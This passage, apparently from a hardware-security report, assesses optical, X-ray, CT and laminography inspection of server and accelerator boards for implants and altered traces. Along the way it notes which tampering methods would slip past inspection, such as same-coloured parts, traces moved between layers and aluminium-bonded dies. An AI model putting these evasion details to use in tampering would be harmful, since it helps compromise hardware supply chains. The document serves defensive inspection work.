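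Starodubov and colleagues remove dust from their optical images by deleting every region smaller than 400 pixels, but this can also delete small implants. On their largest board, 400 pixels cover at least 1.6 square millimetres. The resistor that Hudson's implant replaced covers about 1.3, so the rule would erase an implant of that size. On their smallest board, 70 by 50 mm, the same rule could be harmless if the board filled the frame. A filter that removes narrow features also removes thin wires, however long they are.

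An attacker who knows the tolerances can make changes that stay within them. Starodubov and colleagues note that neither their method nor a person can find a part in an optical image if it is the same colour as the board. They mean this as a technical limitation, but an attacker could also use it to hide a part. Height measurement or low-angle lighting would be the obvious countermeasure.

### What the trials measured

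Most published trials test for manufacturing faults, and few involve deliberate tampering. In the closest exception, which *FPIC* cites, De Oliveira and colleagues found modifications to fuel pump controller boards by comparing image features with those of reference boards. Public data are also scarce. According to *FPIC*, the largest public collection in 2021 had 165 boards, and *FPIC*'s own collection has 93.

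Liu and colleagues, whose work Siemens sponsored, ran the most informative recent test. They used two versions of 50 production-line images, one clean and one with injected defects. Each image showed eight boards. Their network found 92 per cent of the 305 defects and raised one false alarm on the clean images, or one per 400 boards. EfficientAD, an established method, found 58 per cent of the defects, and nearly two-thirds of its alarms were false.

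These are good results for a factory, but they don't show that the network would find an implant. Of the 305 defects, 174 were missing parts, 85 were solder bridges, and only nine were extra parts. The network missed about 23 defects, and the results don't break these down by type, so they don't show how many of the extra parts it found. It probably didn't miss all nine, since an extra part is usually easy to see, but nine examples are too few for a reliable detection rate even if it found them all.

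A test from September 2026 shows how important it is to have a reference for the particular board. In *PCB-MC*, Villa, Gibson and Talavera (2026) tested software on 9,435 missing parts across 197 types of board without such a reference. Standard part detectors missed 87 to 93 per cent of them, and a two-stage system built for the task missed 75 per cent. Four methods that score images against normal examples found none. Two of these, PatchCore and PaDiM, had worked moderately well in the test by Liu and colleagues, where all the images came from one production line.

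A missing part is harder to see than an implant, because it leaves only a pair of bare pads. The detectors of Villa and colleagues might therefore do better at finding an added chip, but their result counts against the idea that a general-purpose network could inspect an unfamiliar server board without a golden reference. Edula and colleagues measured the benefit of a reference directly, on boards without parts. With one widely used detector, adding a reference raised the F1 score, which combines the share of defects found and the share of alarms that were correct, from 94.4 to 97.8 per cent. This gain is smaller than the contrast between the other two tests suggests, perhaps because broken traces are visible even without a reference.

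Weiss comes closest to addressing the security problem but provides the least evidence. His preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, shows the system flagging a piggybacked chip, a wire added between two points, and an oscillator replaced with one from another maker. He presents these as cases from real production. He also claims an accuracy above 99.3 per cent, with false positives below 0.5 per cent and false negatives below 1 per cent, but does not state how many boards or alterations these figures are based on. The data are not public, for commercial reasons.

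He also doesn't state what the 0.5 per cent is a percentage of. That rate would be excellent as a share of boards, but as a share of parts it could mean seven false calls on a board with 1,500 parts. His figures for just locating parts are more detailed and less favourable. On clean boards, 96 per cent of the parts the software reported were correct, compared with 78 per cent on dirty scrap boards. Scrap is an extreme case, but a board from a server that has run for years won't look new either.

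Starodubov and colleagues trained a network to sort pictures of parts into five classes, but they tested no altered boards. Combining optical and X-ray images raised the network's accuracy to 91 per cent, about five percentage points higher than with optical images alone. One class consists of parts with two solder joints, which would include both a finished version of Hudson's implant and the resistor it replaces. The network would therefore not expose the implant even if it classified every part correctly.

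| Trial | Material | Alterations | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridman and colleagues | 20 image pairs, 2 of them X-ray | Mostly staged by the researchers | 87% of changed pixels | 20% of flagged pixels |
| Starodubov and colleagues | 100 boards | None | Not tested | Not tested |
| Weiss | Number of boards not given | Described as real; number not given | Over 99% claimed | Under 0.5% claimed |
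| Liu and colleagues | 50 test images of 8 boards each | 305 injected defects, 9 of them extra parts | 92% | 1 on the clean images |
| Villa and colleagues | 615 images of 197 board types | 9,435 missing parts | 0 to 25% | No rate for complete boards |

The pixel scores of Fridman and colleagues need careful interpretation, because a system can mark 87 per cent of the changed pixels and still find every change if it only gets the outlines slightly wrong. They report that the system did find every change. But every image pair contained a change, so the test cannot show how often the system would raise an alarm on an untouched board.

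### What a camera cannot see

A camera cannot capture a finished board's inner copper layers or the solder joints under a processor, except perhaps the outermost row of solder balls from the side. Shielding cans, heat sinks and labels cover more of the surface, and a larger part can hide a chip beneath it. An inspector can remove some of these covers, but not a package that is soldered down.

Cameras also can't show the inside of a part. Like FIREWALK's connector, a modified chip in the original package has the right size, height and solder. Its markings can be right too, since whoever made the substitute could copy them. Better cameras won't reveal the change, so the inspector needs radiation that passes through plastic and fibreglass and is absorbed differently by copper, solder and silicon.

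## What X-rays show through copper, solder and silicon

X-rays pass through plastic and fibreglass with little loss, but metal blocks far more of the beam, so an X-ray image of a board is mostly a shadow picture of its metal. A simple law determines how dark each shadow is, and therefore which implants stand out and which almost disappear.

### From the tube to the shadow

In an X-ray tube, a high voltage accelerates electrons from a hot filament into a metal target, often tungsten. The electrons stop abruptly at a spot on the target, which emits a small part of their energy as X-ray photons. The photons spread out in a cone, pass through the board and strike a flat detector behind it. In many detectors, one layer turns the X-rays into visible light and a grid of light sensors records it. Each pixel measures the radiation that arrives along one line from the spot.

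Because the cone spreads, the shadow is larger than the board. If a is the distance from the source to the board and b the distance from the source to the detector, the magnification is

M = b / a

Asadi placed a chip 22.4 mm from the source and the detector 805 mm from the source, which magnified the chip 36 times. For a whole board, he used a magnification of about 1.4, which gave a view about 50 mm wide at 0.049 mm per pixel.

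### How much each material absorbs

For photons of a single energy, the University of Sheffield's *X-ray mass absorption coefficients (Cu-Kα)* gives the law in terms of power, which amounts to

I = I₀ exp(−μx)

I₀ is the intensity of the beam entering the material, I is the intensity of the beam leaving it, and x is the material's thickness. The linear attenuation coefficient μ measures how strongly the material weakens the beam per unit of length. Tables usually list μ/ρ, where ρ is the density, because this ratio hardly depends on whether the material is solid, liquid or gas.

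For photons of 60 keV, the energy an electron gains across 60,000 volts, 1969 tables from the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) give mass attenuation coefficients of 0.322 cm²/g for silicon and 1.62 cm²/g for copper. Hubbell and Seltzer's *X-Ray Mass Attenuation Coefficients* (1996) contains the current tables, but the older values are accurate enough here. RF Cafe's *materials properties* lists the density of silicon as 2.34 g/cm³, and the Particle Data Group's *Atomic and nuclear properties of copper (Cu)* lists that of copper as 8.96 g/cm³.

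For silicon, μ is 0.322 × 2.34, or 0.753 per centimetre. A die (the bare piece of silicon in a chip) 0.1 mm thick has μx = 0.0075 and removes about 0.75 per cent of the beam. For copper, μ is 14.5 per centimetre, so about 5 micrometres of copper remove as much as the die. Twenty copper layers of 35 micrometres each total 0.7 mm, which gives μx = 1.02 and removes 64 per cent of the beam.

The same calculation for other parts of a board, with typical thicknesses, gives these values at 60 keV:

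| Material and object | μ per cm | Thickness | Share of beam removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon die | 0.75 | 0.1 mm | 0.75% |
| Aluminium bond wire | 0.76 | 0.025 mm | 0.2% |
| Copper bond wire | 14.5 | 0.025 mm | 3.6% |
| Copper trace | 14.5 | 0.035 mm | 5% |
| Copper lead frame | 14.5 | 0.15 mm | 20% |
| Tin, as in a small solder bump | 47.7 | 0.05 mm | 21% |
| Tin, as in a solder ball | 47.7 | 0.5 mm | 91% |

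A bare die is therefore faint, and inspectors can usually find it by its connections. Bond wires run from the die to its package, and those Asadi examined were 0.024 to 0.031 mm thick. The lead frame is the sheet of metal that carries the die and forms the chip's legs. Hudson notes that chips look different from resistors in an X-ray image, and this metalwork is the reason. An attacker who could connect a thin die with aluminium alone would leave very little to see, because aluminium absorbs almost exactly as much as silicon.

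Dies also vary in thickness. A die left at the full thickness of its wafer, about 0.75 mm, removes 5.5 per cent of the beam, slightly more than a copper trace does. Contrast is lower inside a plastic package, because the die replaces moulding compound that would also have absorbed some of the beam.

### Noise and exposure time

Photons arrive at random. A pixel that receives N photons on average will vary by about √N from one exposure to the next. If a feature removes a fraction C of the photons, it lowers the count by CN. For this drop to be k times the noise, the exposure must satisfy

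CN ≥ k√N, or N ≥ k² / C²

Halving the contrast therefore quadruples the exposure needed. With k = 5, a cautious choice for an image with millions of pixels, detecting a trace that removes 5 per cent of the beam requires 10,000 photons per pixel, and detecting the 0.1 mm die requires about 440,000.

Asadi kept his detector readings between 5,000 and 60,000 counts, with exposures of 1.2 to 9 seconds. If each count represented one photon, the inspector would have to sum about eight 60,000-count exposures to show the die in a single pixel. That could take over a minute per view, and every exposure adds to the memory chips' radiation dose.

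Comparing a board's X-ray image with a golden reference requires more photons than inspecting the image alone, because the reference is also noisy. If the two images are of equal quality, subtracting one from the other doubles the number of photons needed in each. Averaging many reference images removes most of this increase.

Software can also average over an area. At 0.02 mm per pixel, a 2 by 2 mm die covers 10,000 pixels, and averaging them would reveal it with only 44 photons per pixel. For an object that large, variation between boards is a bigger obstacle than photon noise. If two unaltered boards differ by 5 micrometres in their 0.7 mm total thickness of copper, or 0.7 per cent, the difference between their images is as strong as the die's shadow, and increasing the exposure will not remove it.

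### Choosing the tube voltage

The tube voltage sets the highest photon energy, but most photons have much less energy than that. An average of 60 keV therefore requires a tube voltage well above 60 kV. Mehta and colleagues note that penetration also depends on the filter, a thin sheet of metal in the beam. The filter removes the lowest-energy photons, most of which would stop in the board before reaching the detector.

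NIST's coefficients show what the inspector gains and loses by raising the energy:

| Photon energy | Passes 0.7 mm of copper | Passes 5 mm of copper | Removed by a 0.035 mm trace | Removed by a 0.1 mm die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 keV | 5% | Practically none | 14% | 1.6% |
| 60 keV | 36% | 0.07% | 5% | 0.75% |
| 100 keV | 75% | 13% | 1.4% | 0.43% |
| 150 keV | 87% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.34% |

At higher energies more photons get through, but each feature removes fewer of them. The noise formula shows where the balance lies. To see a thin extra layer of copper, of thickness t, on a board that already has a thickness X of copper, the tube must send toward each pixel at least

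N₀ = k² exp(μX) / (μt)²

photons. This number is smallest when μX = 2, where about 13.5 per cent of the beam gets through. Asadi's working rule was to keep transmission between 20 and 35 per cent. The brighter image makes sense in practice, because the formula leaves out electronic noise and scattered photons, and both do the most harm when the direct beam is weak.

Scattering gets worse as X-ray energy rises. According to NIST's tables, copper absorbs about 85 per cent of the photons it removes from the beam at 60 keV, but only 38 per cent at 150 keV. The rest scatter, and some land elsewhere on the detector, where they form a haze. A haze as bright as the direct image halves the image's contrast.

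The X-ray beam contains a mixture of photon energies, and copper removes the lower-energy photons first. The beam that emerges from a thick board is therefore more penetrating than the one that entered, so an added trace casts a fainter shadow where the beam passes through more copper.

### Blur from the source

If the X-rays came from a single point, every edge would cast a sharp shadow. A real source has a width f, so each edge blurs into a band. Measured on the board, the width of that band is

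blur = f (1 − 1/M)

A source 0.05 mm wide would produce a blur of about 0.014 mm in Asadi's board arrangement and 0.049 mm in his chip arrangement. The chip blur is nearly nine times the 0.0056 mm detail he recorded in that scan, so high magnification is useful only with a very small source. Blur also lowers contrast, by about half for a bond wire 0.025 mm thick that is blurred over twice its width.

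A small source produces fewer photons because the electron beam would melt the target if it put too much power on a tiny spot. Asadi's chip scan ran at 200 kV and 25 microamperes, or 5 watts. Fine detail therefore requires a longer exposure unless the inspector has a better tube.

### All the layers in one picture

Where the beam crosses several materials, their effects add up in the exponent:

I = I₀ exp(−(μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + …))

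Each point in an X-ray image records the total attenuation along the beam's path, which is the same whatever order the materials are in. A single image therefore superimposes every copper layer, the parts on both faces and the solder between them, with no record of depth. A cross-sectional slice would show only one depth, so Mehta and colleagues' description of two-dimensional X-ray images as cross-sectional slices is inaccurate.

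The formula does help with comparison. If I and R are now the intensities at the same point in the inspected and reference images, the software can subtract logarithms instead of brightness:

ln R − ln I = μΔx

Here Δx is the thickness of the added material and μ is its attenuation coefficient. For photons of a single energy, an extra trace gives the same result, about 0.05 at 60 keV, whether it lies over bare fibreglass or over twenty copper planes. Plain subtraction would give a much smaller difference over the copper planes, where the image is darker, and a fixed threshold might miss the trace there.

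Comparing an X-ray image with the golden reference works only if the board is in the same position as the reference board. In Asadi's arrangement, raising the board by 1 mm shifts a feature 20 mm from the centre of the view by about 0.1 mm, or two pixels. A warped board can cause the same error in only some areas, creating false edges around every solder ball there.

### What a single view finds and misses

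A missing solder ball is the easiest change to find. At 60 keV, a ball 0.5 mm thick lets through 9 per cent of the beam, so its absence makes that spot about eleven times as bright. A solder bridge between two balls is also easy to see, as is a ball of the wrong size. An extra wire or a chip with a metal lead frame also shows clearly, provided nothing much thicker lies in the same line of sight.

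X-rays also reach several places that a camera cannot see into. A shielding can made of 0.2 mm steel removes only about 17 per cent of the beam, so a chip like Elkins's would remain visible under the lid. Circuitry inside a network connector, as in FIREWALK, should appear as metal that is missing from the reference image. If someone has replaced a chip with another in an identical plastic body, X-rays can reveal a different lead frame or pattern of bond wires, but a substitute with the same metalwork is much harder to detect.

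Small changes to inner traces are hard to detect with X-rays. If someone moves a trace to the layer directly above, the total thickness of copper stays the same and the shadow barely changes. Adding a short trace changes the total, but on a crowded board its 5 per cent shadow falls among hundreds of others. Solder causes false alarms of similar strength, because 0.011 mm of tin absorbs as much as a 0.035 mm copper trace, and untampered joints can easily differ by that amount.

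An implant directly behind a thick metal part, such as a power inductor, may receive too few photons to leave a usable shadow. Grey level alone can't identify a material, as the comparison of tin and copper shows. Mehta and colleagues accept that X-ray images alone can't identify components. Asadi reports that his X-ray resolution was too coarse to show a bond wire lifting off its pad. Laminography and tomography use many views to recover the depth information that a single image lacks.

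### Copper planes and cooling on accelerator boards

The twenty copper layers in the worked example are realistic for AI hardware. *Why AI GPUs Require 30+ Layer HDI PCBs* (Wu, 2026) gives 20 to 24 layers for the baseboard of NVIDIA's DGX H100 server and 32 to 40 or more for a switch board in the later GB200 rack. The board supplier ALLPCB estimates 20 layers for a high-end accelerator module and 26 for the baseboard under it, based on the older DGX A100. These figures come from suppliers, not from NVIDIA's specifications.

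The table assumes that every layer is solid copper 0.035 mm thick and uses the highest layer count given for each board:

| Board | Layers | Passes at 60 keV | Passes at 100 keV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop motherboard (Wu) | 6–8 | 67% | 89% |
| Enterprise server board (Wu) | 10–14 | 49% | 82% |
| Accelerator module (ALLPCB) | 20 | 36% | 75% |
| DGX H100 baseboard (Wu) | 20–24 | 30% | 71% |
| GB200 switch board (Wu) | 32–40 or more | 13% | 56% |
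| Rubin midplane and some other boards (I-Connect007) | Up to 104 | 0.5% | 22% |

These values are pessimistic, because signal layers are mostly bare insulation and many layers are thinner than the assumed 0.035 mm. Power and ground planes cover most of the board, though, and can be thicker than that. Copper planes alone don't make these boards opaque, but the inspector has to use higher energies to see through them, and a die or an added trace is fainter at those energies.

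If an accelerator module is X-rayed while mounted on its baseboard, the beam must pass through the layers of both boards. By ALLPCB's estimates, the two boards have 46 layers in total, which would let through about 10 per cent of the beam at 60 keV. The image would also superimpose the two boards, the large connectors between them and the parts on all four faces. Separating the boards first gives a brighter and much simpler image of each.

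How much the stiffeners on the OCP module affect the X-ray image depends on their metal. At 60 keV, 1 mm of steel removes 61 per cent of the beam, while 1 mm of aluminium removes 7 per cent. A stiffener of constant thickness mainly dims the image, but its edges and screw holes must line up with the reference.

Cold plates are a greater obstacle. Lockwood describes NVIDIA's Rubin server blades on display, counting four cold plates for the graphics processors and two for the main processors. He also mentions dense copper heat pipes that cool other parts, but gives no thicknesses. A plate that put 5 mm of solid copper in the beam would make the exposure at 60 keV about 1,400 times as long. At 100 keV, imaging a trace through the plate would still take roughly 90 times the exposure required at 60 keV without it, assuming the same tube output.

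A cold plate also has internal channels and fins, whose shadows overlap the circuit below. A replacement plate with slightly different fins would set off alarms across the processor, and a change in the amount of coolant inside could do the same. Taking the plate off removes both problems, but someone has to disconnect the liquid cooling and refit it after the inspection.

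## Laminography and tomography: separating the layers to find altered traces

Inspectors need X-ray images from several directions to tell which layer a trace is on, because layers at different depths shift relative to one another as the direction changes. Computed tomography (CT) uses views from all around an object to reconstruct it in three dimensions. Laminography reconstructs flat objects in a similar way from slanted views. Both produce a volume of voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, in which an inspector can look at one copper layer at a time.

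### From views to voxels

In a CT scan, the board turns between a fixed source and detector, and the detector records an image every fraction of a degree. Asadi took 1,601 views of each area he scanned, and his images were about 1,000 pixels wide. During half a turn, a point at the edge of the scanned area moves along an arc about 1,570 pixels long, so taking 1,600 views over that half turn limits its movement between views to roughly one pixel.

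The software converts every reading into the total attenuation along its ray. If the ray travels a distance Δx through each voxel it crosses, then

ln(I₀ / I) = (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₙ) Δx

where I₀ and I are as before, and μ₁ to μₙ are the attenuation coefficients of the voxels. Each reading gives one equation, and the coefficients are the unknowns. There are a great many of them. The volumes that Wang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *PSF-Informed Reconstruction*, computed for two real boards have 262 million voxels each.

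Filtered back-projection avoids solving all these equations. It spreads the values of each view back along the rays that produced them and adds up the results. The values build up where rays from all the views cross at a piece of copper, but they also leave faint streaks along the rest of each ray, which surround a dot of copper with a wide halo. To prevent this, the software first filters each view to strengthen the finest detail most. This gives every bright feature a dark margin, which cancels the halo when the software adds the views together.

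Iterative reconstruction starts from a guess, calculates the views that the guess would produce, and corrects it by the mismatch:

x_new = x + λAᵀ(y − Ax)

In this formula, x is the current volume, y the measured views, and Ax the views calculated from x. Aᵀ spreads the mismatch back along the rays, and λ sets the size of the correction. The software repeats this correction many times. It can also use prior knowledge, such as the object's shape, which helps when views are missing. Wang and colleagues still consider iterative methods far too slow and memory-intensive for routine use.

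### Voxel size and field of view

The magnification M is again the distance from source to detector divided by the distance from source to object. If p is the width of a detector pixel and W the width of the whole detector, then

voxel size = p / M
field of view = W / M

Wang and colleagues placed the centre of the scanned area 16.12 mm and the detector 197.48 mm from the source, so M was 12.25. Their detector had 1,536 pixels across, each 0.1 mm wide. The formulas give a voxel of 0.0082 mm and a field of view of 12.5 mm. At that scale a copper layer 0.035 mm thick spans about four voxels, and a trace 0.13 mm wide spans 16.

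Raising the magnification shrinks the voxel and the field of view by the same factor. The detector would need about 20,800 pixels across to cover the 170 mm length of an accelerator module in one scan at this voxel size. Inspectors instead scan large boards in many small fields, and the number of fields largely determines how long an inspection takes.

### Why a wide, flat board suits CT badly

A board must clear the X-ray source as it turns, so a module 102 mm wide turning about its long axis needs that axis to be more than 51 mm from the source. With the detector at the distance Wang and colleagues used, this limits the magnification M to at most 3.9 and the voxel size to at least 0.026 mm. Moving the detector back to 625 mm would restore the original magnification, but each view would need ten times the exposure because the beam spreads out over the longer distance. A server board 400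 mm wide would need the detector nearly 2.5 metres away and about 150 times the original exposure.

Copper causes the second problem. Turning the board by an angle α from face-on lengthens the beam's path through it by a factor of 1/cos α. Twenty solid copper layers let through 36 per cent of a 60 keV beam face-on, as calculated earlier, but only 13 per cent at 60 degrees and 0.3 per cent at 80 degrees. Edge-on, a ray can run along a copper sheet for 100 mm or more, and practically nothing gets through. Views with so little signal produce streaks and dark bands across the reconstructed board. The beam also loses its lower-energy photons early, as described above for single images, so readings along the longest paths underestimate the copper.

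Traditional CT can resolve the layers of small boards, although Yang, Wang and Liu (2010) conclude in *New reconstruction method for x-ray testing of multilayer printed circuit board* that it cannot do so for plate-like objects. Asadi recovered every layer of a four-layer and a six-layer board with CT, using voxels of about 0.048 mm. His exposures varied sixfold within a scan, from 1.5 to 9 seconds on the six-layer board, presumably because views near edge-on needed more photons. A 20-layer board several times as wide would be much harder.

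### Slanted views

In laminography, the beam always crosses the board at the same oblique angle. Either the source and detector circle around an axis perpendicular to the board, or the board rotates in its own plane. The beam therefore passes through about the same amount of copper in every view, and the source can come as close to the board as the parts on its surface allow.

The layers separate because of parallax. Suppose the beam tilts by an angle τ from the perpendicular. Over a full turn, the shadow of a point at height z above the central plane moves around a circle on the detector whose radius, for a thin board, is

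shift = M z tan τ

With the 45-degree tilt and magnification that Wang and colleagues used, a point 0.2 mm above the central plane traces a circle of radius 2.45 mm, or about 25 pixels. To focus on that layer, the software moves each view back by the corresponding shift and adds the views together. Copper on that layer then lines up, while copper on other layers lands in a different place in each view and blurs.

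Tall parts limit how close the source can come to the board. In Wang and colleagues' setup, the source was only 11.4 mm vertically from the board's central plane. If a connector or heat sink forced the source to stay 50 mm away, with the detector at the same distance, M would drop to 2.8 and the voxel would grow to 0.036 mm, about the thickness of a copper layer.

### The blur that remains between layers

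Blurred copper does not disappear. Consider a long, straight trace of width w on a layer a distance d from the one in focus. With simple addition of the views, the share of its contrast that remains at the centre of the blur is

ghost = (2/π) arcsin(w / (2d tan τ))

provided the circle is wider than the trace. For a trace 0.13 mm wide on a layer 0.2 mm away, a steeper tilt gives a weaker ghost but also a longer path through the copper:

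| Tilt from perpendicular | Ghost, as share of full contrast | 60 keV beam passing twenty copper layers |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 38% | 31% |
| 45° | 21% | 24% |
| 60° | 12% | 13% |

Ghosts from different layers add up. Suppose a trace has a gap, with parallel traces directly above and below it. At 45 degrees, those two traces each add 21 per cent of the brightness of real copper to the gap, and a third trace two layers away adds another 10 per cent. The gap then appears at just over half the brightness of real copper, so software that counts anything above half brightness as copper would miss it.

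Slanted views can't determine the depth of the middle of a solid copper plane, because a large, uniform sheet looks the same however far the software shifts it. Only the plane's edges and holes show which layer it is on. In *LaminoDiff*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this gap in the data a missing cone, because the unmeasured region is cone-shaped when engineers plot detail by direction and fineness. The gap also stretches small features in depth, so copper from one layer can appear in the image of the neighbouring layer.

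Better filtering reduces the ghosts. The usual filter for cone-shaped beams sharpens each view along the rows of the detector, a rule borrowed from CT. Wang and colleagues derived a filter whose direction turns with the view. On their two boards, it gave sharper edges, fewer ghosts and a clearer view of air bubbles in the solder than two standard methods. They compared the images by eye, without a reference of known accuracy. Their filter also assumes that a layer is much closer to the central plane than the source is. Ghosts became more visible in the outer layers, where this assumption is less accurate.

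Another artefact appears when the board extends beyond the field of view, as a server board nearly always does. In *Wavelet-Optimized Pseudo-3D Accelerated Diffusion Model for Truncated Computed Laminography*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the board into an inner region that every view covers, a surrounding region that only some cover, and an outer region that none cover. Ordinary reconstruction produces a bright ring where the inner and surrounding regions meet, and false grey levels around it.

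The choice between the two methods depends mostly on the size of the board:

| | CT | Laminography |
|---|---|---|
| Views | All round, some nearly edge-on | At one slant |
| Closest approach of the source | Half the board's width | Height of the parts on the surface |
| Detail | Similar in all directions | Finer across the board than in depth |
| Typical artefacts | Streaks and dark bands from long paths through copper | Ghosts of other layers, rings at the edge of the field |
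| Suitable boards | Small boards or cut pieces | Wide boards, one field at a time |

Tamper detection depends heavily on what the inspector compares the scan with. A reference scan from the same machine, with the same tilt and fields, contains the same ghosts and rings, so subtracting it removes most of them. Design files contain none of these artefacts, so to compare a scan with the files fairly, software could simulate scanning a board built to the design and subtract the simulated views from the measured ones.

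### Software that fills in missing detail

Recent work uses diffusion models, neural networks that learn to turn noise into realistic images, to supply detail that the slanted views lack. Zhang and colleagues cut a large server motherboard into 25 pieces that fitted their scanner, because they could not get complete images of it any other way. They used the images to train and test their network on simulated scans of boards larger than the field of view. The typical error, calculated from their scores, was 3.6 per cent of the full brightness range with the network, compared with 6.7 per cent with filtered back-projection. They split the images at random between training and testing, so some test images may closely resemble training images.

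The method is also slow for a whole board. Zhang and colleagues made it about 15 times faster but still needed 342 seconds to reconstruct a volume of about a million voxels on one graphics card. A module measuring 102 by 170 by 2.4 mm contains about 5 billion voxels 0.02 mm wide, so it would take about 20 days if the time grows in proportion.

*LaminoDiff* is trained on pairs of reconstructions of the same simulated board, one from slanted views and one from full CT. Liu and colleagues tested it on ten simulated six-layer boards and a more complex one. They converted each layer into a black-and-white map of copper and counted the pixels that matched the true layout. On the complex board, agreement rose from 84 per cent with a standard reconstruction to 99.3 per cent with *LaminoDiff*, though a simpler network, U-Net, reached 99.0 per cent. *LaminoDiff*'s remaining 0.7 per cent error still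 matters, because on 100 square millimetres of board it covers about 0.7 square millimetres, over 40 times the area of a 0.13 mm break in a trace of the same width. Most of the errors may lie harmlessly along the edges of traces, but the score doesn't show where they are.

Liu and colleagues had no true layout for comparison on three real boards. They measured a stub, the unused end of a via past the last layer it connects, at 0.481 mm. Their reference value, measured manually on the standard reconstruction of the same scan, was 0.479 mm. Because both values come from the same scan, the match is weak evidence of accuracy, but it suggests that the network did not distort the stub.

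These networks are risky for security work. A model may show a cut trace as intact if its training data contained only intact traces, or remove a via if the data never included one at that position. No published test covers either case, but Liu and colleagues observed a related failure in another network, CycleGAN, which broke conductors and added false textures in its output images. Zhang and colleagues reduce the risk by repeatedly forcing the reconstructed volume to agree with the measured views, but this gives little protection where the views contain no information.

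Iterative methods that use design files have the same weakness. Where the measurements are poor, the result moves closer to the design, and the inspector is partly comparing the golden reference with itself. It would be safer to raise alarms from a plain reconstruction and use the enhanced one only to help a person interpret them.

### From a volume to a list of connections

Before software can extract the layers, it has to flatten the board's image. A flat slice through a module 170 mm long that bows by 0.5 mm in the middle would cross two or three copper layers. Within a single field 12.5 mm wide, the bend is almost a plain tilt, but near the end of the module this tilt is still 0.15 mm across the field. The software locates a recognisable surface, such as an outer copper layer, at many points, fits a smooth sheet through those points, and shifts each column of voxels up or down until the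 sheet is flat.

Next, the software identifies which slices belong to each layer. The amount of copper in a slice peaks at each layer and falls in the insulation between layers. With 0.008 mm voxels, several slices show the same layer, and the software can combine them. With 0.048 mm voxels, a copper layer is thinner than one slice, so its signal mixes with the insulation's. *Automated layer identification and segmentation of x‐ray computer tomography imaged PCBs* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this step and the next.

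Segmentation labels every voxel as copper or insulation, and often distinguishes traces, vias and pads. A brightness threshold works on clean images. In *Automated Trace and Copper Plane Extraction of X-ray Tomography Imaged PCBs*, Botero, Ganji and colleagues (2021) combine image processing with graph theory to extract traces and planes without labelled training examples. Other researchers train neural networks. *Automated 3D semantic segmentation of PCB X-ray CT images and netlist extraction* (2025) describes a network that processes the volume in three dimensions instead of one slice at a time.

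Software can then trace the connections. It treats each continuous piece of copper on a layer as one item and joins two items wherever a via touches both. A via can pass through a copper plane without touching it if a ring of bare insulation surrounds the hole. Asadi's CT images of a power layer clearly show both vias that connect to the plane and vias that don't. Misreading one ring would falsely connect a signal to the power supply in the reconstructed circuit, so errors at vias are more serious than ragged edges on traces.

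The result is a netlist, a list of which pins the copper connects, which the inspector compares with the designer's netlist. Forte (2025) describes Python software that rebuilds the board's design files from traces and vias already marked in CT images. These files would let the inspector compare the copper itself, as well as its connections, with the original layout.

### A cut trace and an added via

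Suppose the design routes the data line from the flash chip down through via A, along a trace on layer 3, and up through via B to the BMC. Someone at the factory alters the pattern for layer 3 to leave a 0.2 mm gap in the trace, and adds via C on the flash chip's side of the gap. Via C carries the signal to the top surface, where a short new trace leads to one end of an implant that looks like a resistor. The other end connects to via B, so the data still reach the BMC, but only through the implant.

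In the extracted netlist, the single connection of the design has become two:

| | Connections |
|---|---|
| Design | Flash data pin – via A – layer 3 – via B – BMC data pin |
| Inspected board, first part | Flash data pin – via A – layer 3 – via C – new surface trace – implant |
| Inspected board, second part | Implant – via B – BMC data pin |

The netlist does not change if a layer is slightly out of place or a trace is a little too wide, so ordinary variation rarely causes false calls in this comparison. Finding the gap depends on the voxel size. The gap spans 24 voxels in a scan like that of Wang and colleagues, but only four in one like Asadi's, where noise or a ghost from another layer could more easily make it appear closed. Via C is easier to find because its copper wall passes through the whole board and appears at the same position in slice after slice, while the factory's drilling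 file lists no hole there.

A subtler version replaces the implant with a plain trace. The flash chip and the BMC are still connected, so the netlist matches the design exactly and electrical tests would pass. But the data line now crosses the top surface, where someone could attach a chip to it during a later repair. To catch this change, the inspector has to compare the position of the copper as well as its connections.

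Botero, Wilson and colleagues describe still smaller changes in their 2020 tutorial, *Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering*. Without changing any connection, an attacker can move two inner traces closer together so that one signal disturbs the other, or alter how a trace carries fast signals. They propose measuring trace widths and spacings and comparing them with the design. This requires small voxels, since a voxel in Asadi's scans is more than a third as wide as a 0.13 mm trace.

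Comparing a board with its design files also produces false calls, because factories adjust the files they receive. For instance, they widen traces to allow for etching or remove unused copper rings around vias. An inspector with only the designer's original files would find such differences all over an untampered board.

### How accurately software recovers the copper

Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Pretraining Model based on Multi-Scale Local Visual Field Feature Reconstruction*, give some of the clearest figures on segmentation. They trained a network on 400,000 unlabelled CT images of boards, refined it with 2,366 labelled ones and tested it on 500 more. They measured accuracy by dividing the area where the network's labels and the correct labels overlap by the total area the two cover together. The network averaged 88.6 per cent across vias, wires and pads, against 79.1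 per cent for U-Net.

This score is a poor guide to whether the connections are right. If the software draws a six-pixel-wide trace one pixel too narrow, the score for that trace falls to 83 per cent, even though the connection is still correct. A one-pixel break in a 500-pixel trace lowers the score by only 0.2 per cent, but the netlist then shows a cut that isn't on the board. A better test for tamper detection would count missing and false connections, but none of the experiments in the table reports either.

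| Experiment | Boards | Voxel | Scan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asadi, CT | One of four layers, one of six | 0.049 and 0.048 mm | 9 and 18 hours | Images of all layers; no error rate |
| Wang and colleagues, laminography | Two real boards | 0.008 mm | Time not given | Fewer ghosts, judged by eye |
| Zhang and colleagues, laminography | Two-layer boards and a server motherboard | 0.04 to 0.1 mm | 512 views per field | Error of 3.6% of the brightness range on simulated server-board scans |
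| Liu and colleagues, laminography | 11 simulated test boards, three real boards | About 0.004 mm for the real boards | 360 views of 1 second per field | 99.3 to 99.8% of pixels correct, simulated boards only |
| Chen and colleagues, CT segmentation | 500 test images; layers not given | Not given | Not given | 88.6% average overlap |

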